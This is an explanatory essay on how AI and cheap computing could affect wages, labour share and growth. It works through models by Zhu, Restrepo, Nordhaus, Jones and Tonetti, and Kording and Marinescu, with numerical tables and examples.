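Suppose an AI agent takes two hours to do what a lawyer does in one, and runs on a single chip that rents for $2 an hour. A law firm can then replace an hour of the lawyer's work with $4 of computing, so it will not pay a person more than $4 for that work. If the firm uses both people and AI for the task, the wage must be exactly $4, because otherwise the firm would switch entirely to whichever was cheaper.

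Zhu assumes that a leading AI model needs between half an hour and two hours on an H100 to do an hour of a senior office worker's work, and that a small model needs about three minutes to do an hour of simpler work. These are rough guesses. The table shows the wage ceiling at three H100 rents: the $2 and $5 that Zhu uses, and the $28.50 that Dwarkesh Patel expects if one H100 can do a software engineer's whole job.

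| Chip-hours to replace an hour of human work | $2 rent | $5 rent | $28.50 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (small model, simple task) | $0.10 | $0.25 | $1.43 |
| 1 (leading model, as productive as a person) | $2 | $5 | $28.50 |
| 2 (leading model, half as productive) | $4 | $10 | $57 |
| 4.4 (Patel's engineer) | $8.80 | $22 | $125 |

Patel divides an engineer's annual cost of $250,000 by the 8,760 hours a chip can run in a year, which gives a chip rent of about $28.50 an hour. The engineer works only about 2,000 hours a year, so 4.4 chip-hours replace each hour of the engineer's work. At that rent, the ceiling on the engineer's wage is $125 an hour, which is what the engineer already costs. If the chip worked as fast as the engineer, its rent could rise to $125 an hour before hiring the engineer became cheaper.

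If the ceiling is $2, most people would leave the task to AI and look for other work rather than do it for $2. The ceiling also leaves out anything else that customers pay a person for, such as accepting legal liability. And many jobs include tasks that AI cannot do. Zhu compares a junior paralegal, who spends about 80 per cent of the day on tasks that AI can do, with a senior litigator, who spends about 30 per cent. Cheap computing lowers the value of most of the paralegal's work, but the litigator may earn more, because better preparation makes time in court more productive.

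Better software lowers the wage ceiling even if rents stay the same. If the amount of work the same chips can do triples every year, which is about the recent pace, the engineer's ceiling falls from $125 to under $5 in three years.

The ceiling on wages is strict only when AI and people are interchangeable. Otherwise, wages can rise relative to the cost of AI as firms use more AI per worker. Suppose the cost of AI work halves and firms use four times as much of it with the same number of people. In Zhu's more general equation, wages then fall by 29 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is 4, stay the same if it is 2, and double if it is 1.

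### How wages and chip rents pull on each other

Zhu's equation also gives the highest rent that a chip can bring in by replacing people. If a person charges $60 an hour and a chip takes two hours to do what the person does in one, nobody will pay more than $30 an hour for the chip. While chips are scarce, people still do most of the work, so their pay changes little and the rent on chips rises towards $30. Once there are enough chips to do all of the work, rents fall towards the cost of supplying a chip, and the remaining workers have to accept lower pay or leave.

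*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* describes what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks before companies have the chips to run it. At first, a chip earns as much as the people it replaces, so all new investment goes into chips. As companies add chips, chip rents and wages fall together. Once chips do all of these tasks, adding more displaces nobody and makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise while chip rents keep falling. Eventually a dollar invested in chips earns no more than a dollar invested in anything else.

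AI that could do every job would greatly increase the demand for chips, so it is misleading to put today's rent of about $3 into Zhu's formula and conclude that everyone will soon earn $3 an hour. Philip Trammell makes a similar point about electricity in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If a robot could do someone's job with one kilowatt-hour, power companies could charge far more for that kilowatt-hour than they do now, so today's electricity price doesn't show that no one would hire that person.

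### Work that growth depends on

In the long run, chips may become extremely plentiful. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn if AI could do every job and computing power kept growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is essential to growth, and its value rises without limit if the rest of the economy keeps growing while the amount of this work stays fixed. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

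If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the value of one unit of computing. An extra worker adds as much output as the computing that could replace them, so that is what they earn. People earn most by doing the tasks that take machines the most computing. If an hour of bookkeeping takes a machine one chip-hour and an hour of boiler repair takes ten, someone who can do both earns ten times as much by repairing boilers. People in supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise companies would automate the work.

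The labour share in this economy is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as computing grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers in early 2023. On these figures, eight billion brains did between 80,000 and 8 million times as much calculation as the computers. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, computers will catch up between about 2032 and 2036. The labour share could then be at most a half, and two years later at most 8 per cent. This limit applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work. Computers would catch up sooner if software became more efficient.

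Average pay could still be higher than it is now. Suppose 1,000 workers with a typical mix of skills each earned $50,000 a year before AI and would earn $40,000 on average in the new economy. They could move to a separate zone without AI, work as they did before, and produce $50 million a year instead of $40 million. In a competitive economy somebody would take advantage of that gain, so average pay cannot stay below $50,000, though individual workers could still lose a great deal.

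Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land or energy, they have to outbid companies that use AI. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of these inputs, and that even if it did not, the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. This increase would help workers only if they owned some of the land or received part of the income from it.

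A shortage of chips would also give workers more time to adjust. In Restrepo's model, when computing limits automation, companies automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. When chips are plentiful and software is the limit, people with a particular skill can suddenly lose much of their pay when AI becomes able to do the last task that required that skill.

Restrepo also assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. For example, an AI therapist might be better than a human one because it never tires and is always available. But Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a mild preference for things made by people could keep the labour share high. Machine-made goods might become so plentiful that each doubling of their quantity more than halves the value of an additional unit. People would then spend a shrinking share of their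 income on these goods, while the number of human workers stayed limited.

### The race between automation and machines

While AI can do only some tasks, wages depend on how many machines there are as well as on how many tasks they can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* derives a threshold for this. Count as one machine whatever equipment and computing it takes to replace one worker on the automated tasks. Labour stays scarce as long as

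share of tasks that machines can do < K/(K + L)

where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. With ten machines per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent. Below it, people work only on tasks that machines cannot do, and a worker earns more than a machine. Above it, those tasks can no longer occupy everyone. Some people have to work alongside machines on the same tasks, and all workers end up earning only what a machine earns.

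The table applies the model's equations to tasks that depend strongly on each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). A wage of 1 is what people would earn with no machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 30 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 16.3 |
| 95% | 1 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

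With ten machines per worker, wages peak when machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks and are falling by the time they can do 85 per cent. With 30 machines per worker, wages are still rising when machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, and at that point are ten times as high as with ten machines per worker. A shortage of chips can therefore hold down the average wage, even though it protects people who compete directly with AI. The workers in the table gain from extra machines only while there are still enough tasks that machines cannot do.

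Wages depend on whether investors add machines faster than automation spreads. With the paper's main settings, wages grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. If machines take over 9 per cent, wages grow by 18 per cent, the fastest rate possible in the model. Above 9 per cent automation a year, investors cannot build machines quickly enough to keep up. Wage growth falls to 12 per cent when machines take over 12 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and to zero when they take over 18 per cent.

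The paper also simulates an economy in which machines become able to do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of human work remains. Wages also collapse in that case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

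Two additions to the model shift these paths in opposite directions. If automation also speeds up research, better technology can raise wages along with output, even after people have lost their advantage over machines. If production needs a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even when machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The limited supply of minerals lowers the return on extra machines, so investors stop building enough of them to keep labour scarce.

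The size of the eventual wage collapse is much less certain than the early rise. In the table, people earn the same in a fully automated economy as they would with no machines at all, but this is an assumption. Trammell and Korinek point out that data on today's economy are equally consistent with very different wages after full automation. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so this partly corrects his own earlier result.

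### When cheaper machines raise wages

Suppose a worker uses a $100,000 lathe to make $65,000 worth of furniture parts a year. With interest at 5 per cent and wear at 10 per cent, the lathe costs $15,000 a year to use, which leaves $50,000 for the worker. If a new technology halves the price of lathes, the yearly cost falls to $7,500 and the worker's pay rises to $57,500. If the technology lets the worker make parts worth $5,000 more a year with the same lathe, competition between employers passes that gain to the worker too. Lathe owners cannot keep the gain, because other investors would supply lathes for the ordinary return.

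Caselli and Manning prove a general version of this in *Robot Arithmetic* (2017). Better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data, they have become relatively cheaper. Even if they become more expensive, at least one type of worker must gain, and if people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain.

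The idea had already appeared in a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who concluded that technology could lower wages only by requiring so much more capital that interest rates rose sharply (Digitopoly, 2019).

Caselli and Manning assume competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If companies gained enough market power to raise their profit margins, or if robots needed a rare mineral, the benefits could go to the companies or the mineral's owners instead of to workers. The proof also compares economies only after they have settled down, so it doesn't cover the transition, when a rush to build robots and factories could temporarily make machinery more expensive. More expensive AI chips would violate the condition on prices only if they made investment goods as a whole more expensive relative to consumer goods.

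The assumption about interest rates is the weakest for an economy transformed by AI. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for new technology to raise interest rates, but the economies they compare have no long-run growth. Under the Ramsey rule, growth of 30 per cent a year could raise the interest rate to about 31 per cent. In a comment on Digitopoly, the economist Ben Moll says that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo overturn the result by assuming that investors supply more capital only if they get a higher return.

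The proof also does not cover robots that can do everything people can. Caselli and Manning say that, in this case, wages and prices in their model would both fall to zero, an outcome they describe as total abundance. They say that explaining how an economy could get there would need a different model.

### When people cannot afford their tools

Robots could use the lathe too. If a robot makes so much with it that investors earn 60 per cent a year, nobody will rent the lathe to a person for a lower return. Using it for a year then costs $70,000, which is more than the worker can make with it, so the worker has to go back to hand tools and earns, say, $10,000 a year. The table shows the worker's pay at different interest rates and lathe prices.

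| Interest rate | $100,000 lathe | $50,000 lathe | $20,000 lathe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $57,500 | $62,000 |
| 30% | $25,000 | $45,000 | $57,000 |
| 60% | $10,000, by hand | $30,000 | $51,000 |

Cheaper lathes would help the worker, but more lathes at the same price would not, as long as each new one can return 60 per cent when a robot runs it. At 60 per cent interest, a lathe's price would have to fall to about $21,000 for the worker to earn $50,000 again. People are therefore most at risk if AI raises the return on capital much faster than it lowers the price of the tools they use.

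In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages fall when investment moves from people's equipment to robots. If a third of the income from the work people do with equipment goes to the equipment's owners, doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 29 per cent. To prevent this, technology that helps human workers would have to improve at least half as fast as robots do.

People could also lose access to land and energy. The wage formula in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* can show how much shortages of land and ordinary capital would each lower wages. Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income, ordinary capital 35 per cent and land 5 per cent, and AI increases the total workforce tenfold. If the amount of ordinary capital stays the same, wages fall by 60 per cent. If it also grows tenfold, they fall by only 11 per cent, because only land is in short supply. Even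 a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital lowers wages by only 29 per cent. A delay in building factories and railways could therefore lower wages more at first than a shortage of land.

Better technology can outweigh these losses, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that wages would rise for many years after AI could do every job. But technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers would keep making land and energy scarcer. Wages could fall to the cost of running an AI worker, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person.

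Epoch AI's article gives a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These figures are one author's guesses rather than the output of a model. They allow for the possibility that laws will protect human workers or that customers will prefer them.

Trammell explains that land is important because having less of it per worker can cause diminishing returns as the economy grows. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and all capital is alike, wages fall reliably only when there are such diminishing returns.

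### Comparative advantage and its limits

Optimists often argue that people will still have paid work even if AI is better at everything, because computing is limited and has more valuable uses. Economists call this comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing.

Suppose an hour on a chip can do either $100 of research or an hour of bookkeeping. A company that cannot do without the bookkeeping will pay a person up to $100 to do it, since that frees the chip for research. If the bookkeeping is worth only $20, the person earns at most $20. After a large increase in the supply of chips, an extra hour of research might be worth only $2. The company can then use a chip for the bookkeeping at a cost of $2, so a person can earn no more than that. People may still have a comparative advantage in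 bookkeeping and find work, but they could not live on the pay.

Zhu and Epoch AI both object that comparative advantage determines who does which work but does not guarantee a good wage. Restrepo adds that when a small country trades with an enormous one, the enormous country may produce both goods and set their relative price. People are in the small country's position in an economy with vast amounts of computing, where computing may do both kinds of work and set the relative price of human work.

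Comparative advantage therefore protects pay only while the computing that could replace an hour of human work has other uses worth at least a decent wage. Zhu suggests that governments could raise the wage ceiling by taxing computing. If pre-tax rents for computing stayed the same, a 50 per cent tax would raise a ceiling of $2 to $3. But if software tripled the work each chip could do, the ceiling would fall to $1 within a year.

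## What stays scarce, and whether cheap computing can carry the whole economy

When a good becomes very cheap, people may buy so much more of it that it takes up most of their spending, or they may spend less on it and more on other things. In the second case, further improvements in the good add less and less to economic growth, however fast they come.

### How a falling price changes a good's share of spending

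Suppose people spend 10 per cent of their income on computing and the rest on haircuts. The price of computing halves every two years, as in Hanson's model, while a haircut takes as much work as ever. Computing then improves by 34.7 per cent a year, and total consumption grows by that rate times computing's share of spending. The table shows what happens at two elasticities of substitution between computing and haircuts.

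| Year | Price of computing | Computing's share, elasticity 0.5 | Total growth | Computing's share, elasticity 2 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 3.5% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 31% | 11% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 64% | 22% |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99% | 34% |

When the price of computing falls to a quarter and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy twice as much computing relative to haircuts, so they spend half as much on it relative to haircuts. Even free computing would leave them only 23 per cent better off than at the start, including the gain from extra haircuts as computer makers become barbers. If the elasticity is 2, people buy 16 times as much computing relative to haircuts and spend four times as much on it. Total growth then climbs towards 34.7 per cent a year but never exceeds it.

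### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether the American economy is on the path shown in the right-hand columns. The haircut example illustrates the demand-side route, in which consumers shift their spending towards goods that improve quickly. This shift can raise growth at most to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

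On the supply-side route, businesses replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Growth by this route has no upper limit, because the economy also uses information capital to make more of it. In Nordhaus's simulation, the amount of labour is fixed, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades and then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. If the elasticity were below one, capital's share of income would shrink instead, and output per person would eventually stop growing.

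To test the demand-side route, Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. When a category's price fell faster than others, its share of spending tended to fall slightly. This shift has slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The table lists the six supply-side tests. Its last column comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows three of the tests and was last updated in July.

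| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Still rising |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes | Still rising |
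| Industries that use computers show hidden gains | No | Not tracked |

The first test is the most important but also the least conclusive. For 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimates an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.08 if technology improved both equally, but 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them.

If computers get cheaper relative to other capital and their share of the total value of capital still grows, businesses must be readily replacing other capital with computers, which means the elasticity of substitution is above 1. By this measure, the elasticity for computers was 1.33 between 1965 and 1989 but only 0.60 between 2000 and 2015. For software it was still 1.25 in the later period. The fourth test also accounts for falling prices, by counting a better computer at the same price as more capital. Even so, the ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since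 1960.

The sixth test is for progress that official statistics miss. If statisticians had badly underestimated improvements in computers, industries that use them, such as airlines and steelmakers, would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. But from 1987 to 2014, only the computer and electronics industry had exceptional productivity growth, at 8 per cent a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that growth of 20 per cent a year, his threshold, was about a century away or more. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of income, and capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. The American labour share has since fallen to 53 per cent, leaving 47 per cent for capital. At the same pace, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about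 2096, close to his estimate of 2100.

### What the investment boom does to the tests

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and finds nothing decisive overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which were rising long before the AI boom. The Lab compares recent values with the 2010 level, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing an old trend.

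A more direct sign of machines making machines would be a rise in the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital, across the whole supply chain. At 100 per cent, nobody in the chain would earn wages. This share has been flat or slightly falling.

American labour productivity rose by 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after the Lab's last update. That is consistent with an acceleration, but productivity often jumps for a quarter or two and then falls back.

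The boom has probably raised information capital's share further, but some of the rise would come from higher prices rather than new machines. The test values equipment at current prices, so a sixfold rise in the price of memory, like the one in the year to May 2026, increases information capital's share even if nobody installs more equipment. Higher spending on chips also doesn't prove that the elasticity is above one, because rents and the number of chips rose together in 2026, which means buyers wanted more computing at any given price.

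The Lab dropped the fourth test, the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could either rise or fall. In a boom, companies may buy many chips before the chips produce much, which raises the ratio. But if machines later made everything and kept improving, each dollar of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall.

All these tests are also limited because they measure how well past computers replaced people, and most of those could do only a small part of anyone's job. The elasticity might be much higher for an AI that could do whole jobs, but the data would show this only after companies had started using it widely.

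### Growth held back by its weakest links

The economist William Baumol observed that industries where productivity hardly improves take a rising share of spending. A kindergarten teacher can look after about as many children as one could in 1970, but the school has to match the pay in industries that have become far more productive, so the cost of each child's place rises. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI. Even if machines do most tasks very well, essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth and take a growing share of the economy's income.

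Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, have since tried to measure how strong this effect is. They call the slow tasks weak links and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour well below one. The income share of computers is also consistent with a low figure. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of American business income during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. A new technology can therefore take a growing share of income while it spreads to new uses and a shrinking share later, and AI could still be in the first phase.

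For household spending, by contrast, Nordhaus reports that computers' share rose from about 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in the decade after 2000, which fits an elasticity of 1.25.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at a fixed group of tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of output now spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. Work that people could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of output. An unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and more than threefold if σ is 0.75.

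These figures leave out what the displaced office workers do next. If office workers made up half the workforce and all lost their jobs, then moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the amount of that work would double. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48 per cent instead of less than a fifth. This would still be a one-off gain, and it depends on workers being able to change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

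### When physical work limits intelligence

Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that the economy needs both intelligence and physical work, and that beyond some point more intelligence adds little to output. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought.

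Suppose each sector starts with half of income and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Doubling intelligence then raises total output by a third. Ten times as much intelligence raises output by 82 per cent, and a hundred times as much raises it by 98 per cent. No amount can more than double it. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation.

Wages depend on how quickly people move into physical work. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise at first because cheaper intelligence makes everyone more productive, then fall as displaced office workers compete for physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise while office work is being automated and then level off.

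The evidence for saturation is indirect. Kording and Marinescu point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, that each scientist has produced smaller advances as the number of scientists has grown, and that language models had added little to productivity across the economy by late 2025. The IQ studies cover only the narrow human range, so they cannot show what a much more capable machine would add. The early gains from language models could also have been small because companies were still learning to use them.

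The economist Jakub Growiec uses a similar division, between hardware, which does physical work, and software, which supplies the instructions. Hardware includes human muscles and machines, and software includes human thought and computer programs. Within each category, people and machines can replace each other, but hardware and software are complements, so production needs both. A warehouse with planning software still needs someone to lift the boxes, so automating only the planning makes the lifting more valuable. If robots can also lift the boxes, the warehouse no longer needs people for either task.

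### Removing one bottleneck after another

The calculations for software and office work hold the list of automated tasks fixed, but Jones and Tonetti's historical work suggests that changes to this list matter most. They estimate that American productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87 per cent lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Past growth came largely from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

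This is the main reply to the bottleneck argument, and it is why growth can still explode in the model by Davidson and colleagues if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations show roughly how fast that is. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining human tasks, which raises the output of each. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and people otherwise get no better at their work, then

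growth that human work can support = x/(1 − σ)

By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, a pace that supports growth of about 2.5 per cent a year when σ is 0.3. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require machines to take over 21 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, about 12 times the historical pace. People's share of tasks would then shrink from 19 per cent to 1 per cent in 14 years. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate.

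These figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks that machines did in each period. They think this was the best method available, but if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines have improved much more slowly relative to people than the main results imply.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with research automated alongside production. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and machines can eventually do every task, income in the simulation becomes infinite around 2060. But if even a few per cent of tasks always require people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the simulation sets at half a per cent a year.

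Market incentives could direct automation towards the bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks are complements, the ones machines do worst are the most valuable to improve, so investors put more capital into them. This produces more data on those tasks, and machines' performance on them catches up. Automation then spreads quickly enough for capital's share of income to rise, despite Baumol's effect. The argument works less well for tasks that machines cannot start learning because nobody lets them try, such as delivering babies.

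Robots could remove the limit described in the saturation argument. In the earlier example, unlimited intelligence could only double output because the amount of physical work was fixed. If robot factories doubled the amount of physical work, output could double again, and it could keep doubling as long as the factories did. Each doubling would take about a year at the self-reproduction rates Binder calculated. Kording and Marinescu do not rule this out, but they expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long physical work will limit output.

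*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines when the bottleneck would be permanent. If total computing is limited, people can keep some physical work simply because replacing them would take too much computing. If computing grows without limit, people keep essential physical work only if some part of it could not be automated with any amount of computing.

### Which prices would rise relative to computing

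As computing gets cheaper, everything else becomes more expensive relative to it. Views differ on which goods would rise most in relative price and take a growing share of spending.

| View | Largest price rises relative to computing |
|---|---|
| Weak links | Care, teaching, repairs and other work that people still do |
| Saturation of intelligence | Physical labour, buildings, machinery and energy |
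| Growiec's hardware and software | Robots, machinery and energy, and chips relative to the programs they run |
| Robots do all the physical work | Land, minerals and human attention |

In the last row, robots and machinery also get cheaper, because factories can make more of them. The first three rows could therefore describe the early years of a boom, and the last row could describe the later years.

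**Energy** is a produced good, so its price depends mainly on how quickly companies can build power plants and how much interest they pay. More efficient chips can reduce the need for energy. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. But people have run far more calculations as each became cheaper, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that American electricity generation is growing slightly faster than its historical average.

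Minerals become more expensive as miners use up the best ores, though recycling and substitutes slow the rise. But nobody can make more land in the places where people want to be. If AI made everyone richer, they would bid against each other for the same houses near the beach. Cheaper computing would help only indirectly, for example by letting people work from somewhere else.

**Regulated services** can stay expensive because of the law. Suppose a licensed doctor has to approve every prescription and can check 20 an hour. If AI makes diagnosis free, more patients will ask for prescriptions, but the number of doctors will still limit the number of approvals. The fee for an approval may therefore rise. Unlike the scarcity of land, this scarcity can end as soon as legislators let AI approve prescriptions without a doctor.

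**Human attention** is limited by the number of people and the hours they are awake. AI could make a million new films a year, but an audience with three free hours an evening could not watch more films than it does now. The films would earn their makers almost nothing, while advertisers might pay more for each hour of the audience's time. Patients who want a person to listen to them would face the same limit, because a therapist who sees 25 people a week cannot see 250, even with excellent note-taking software.
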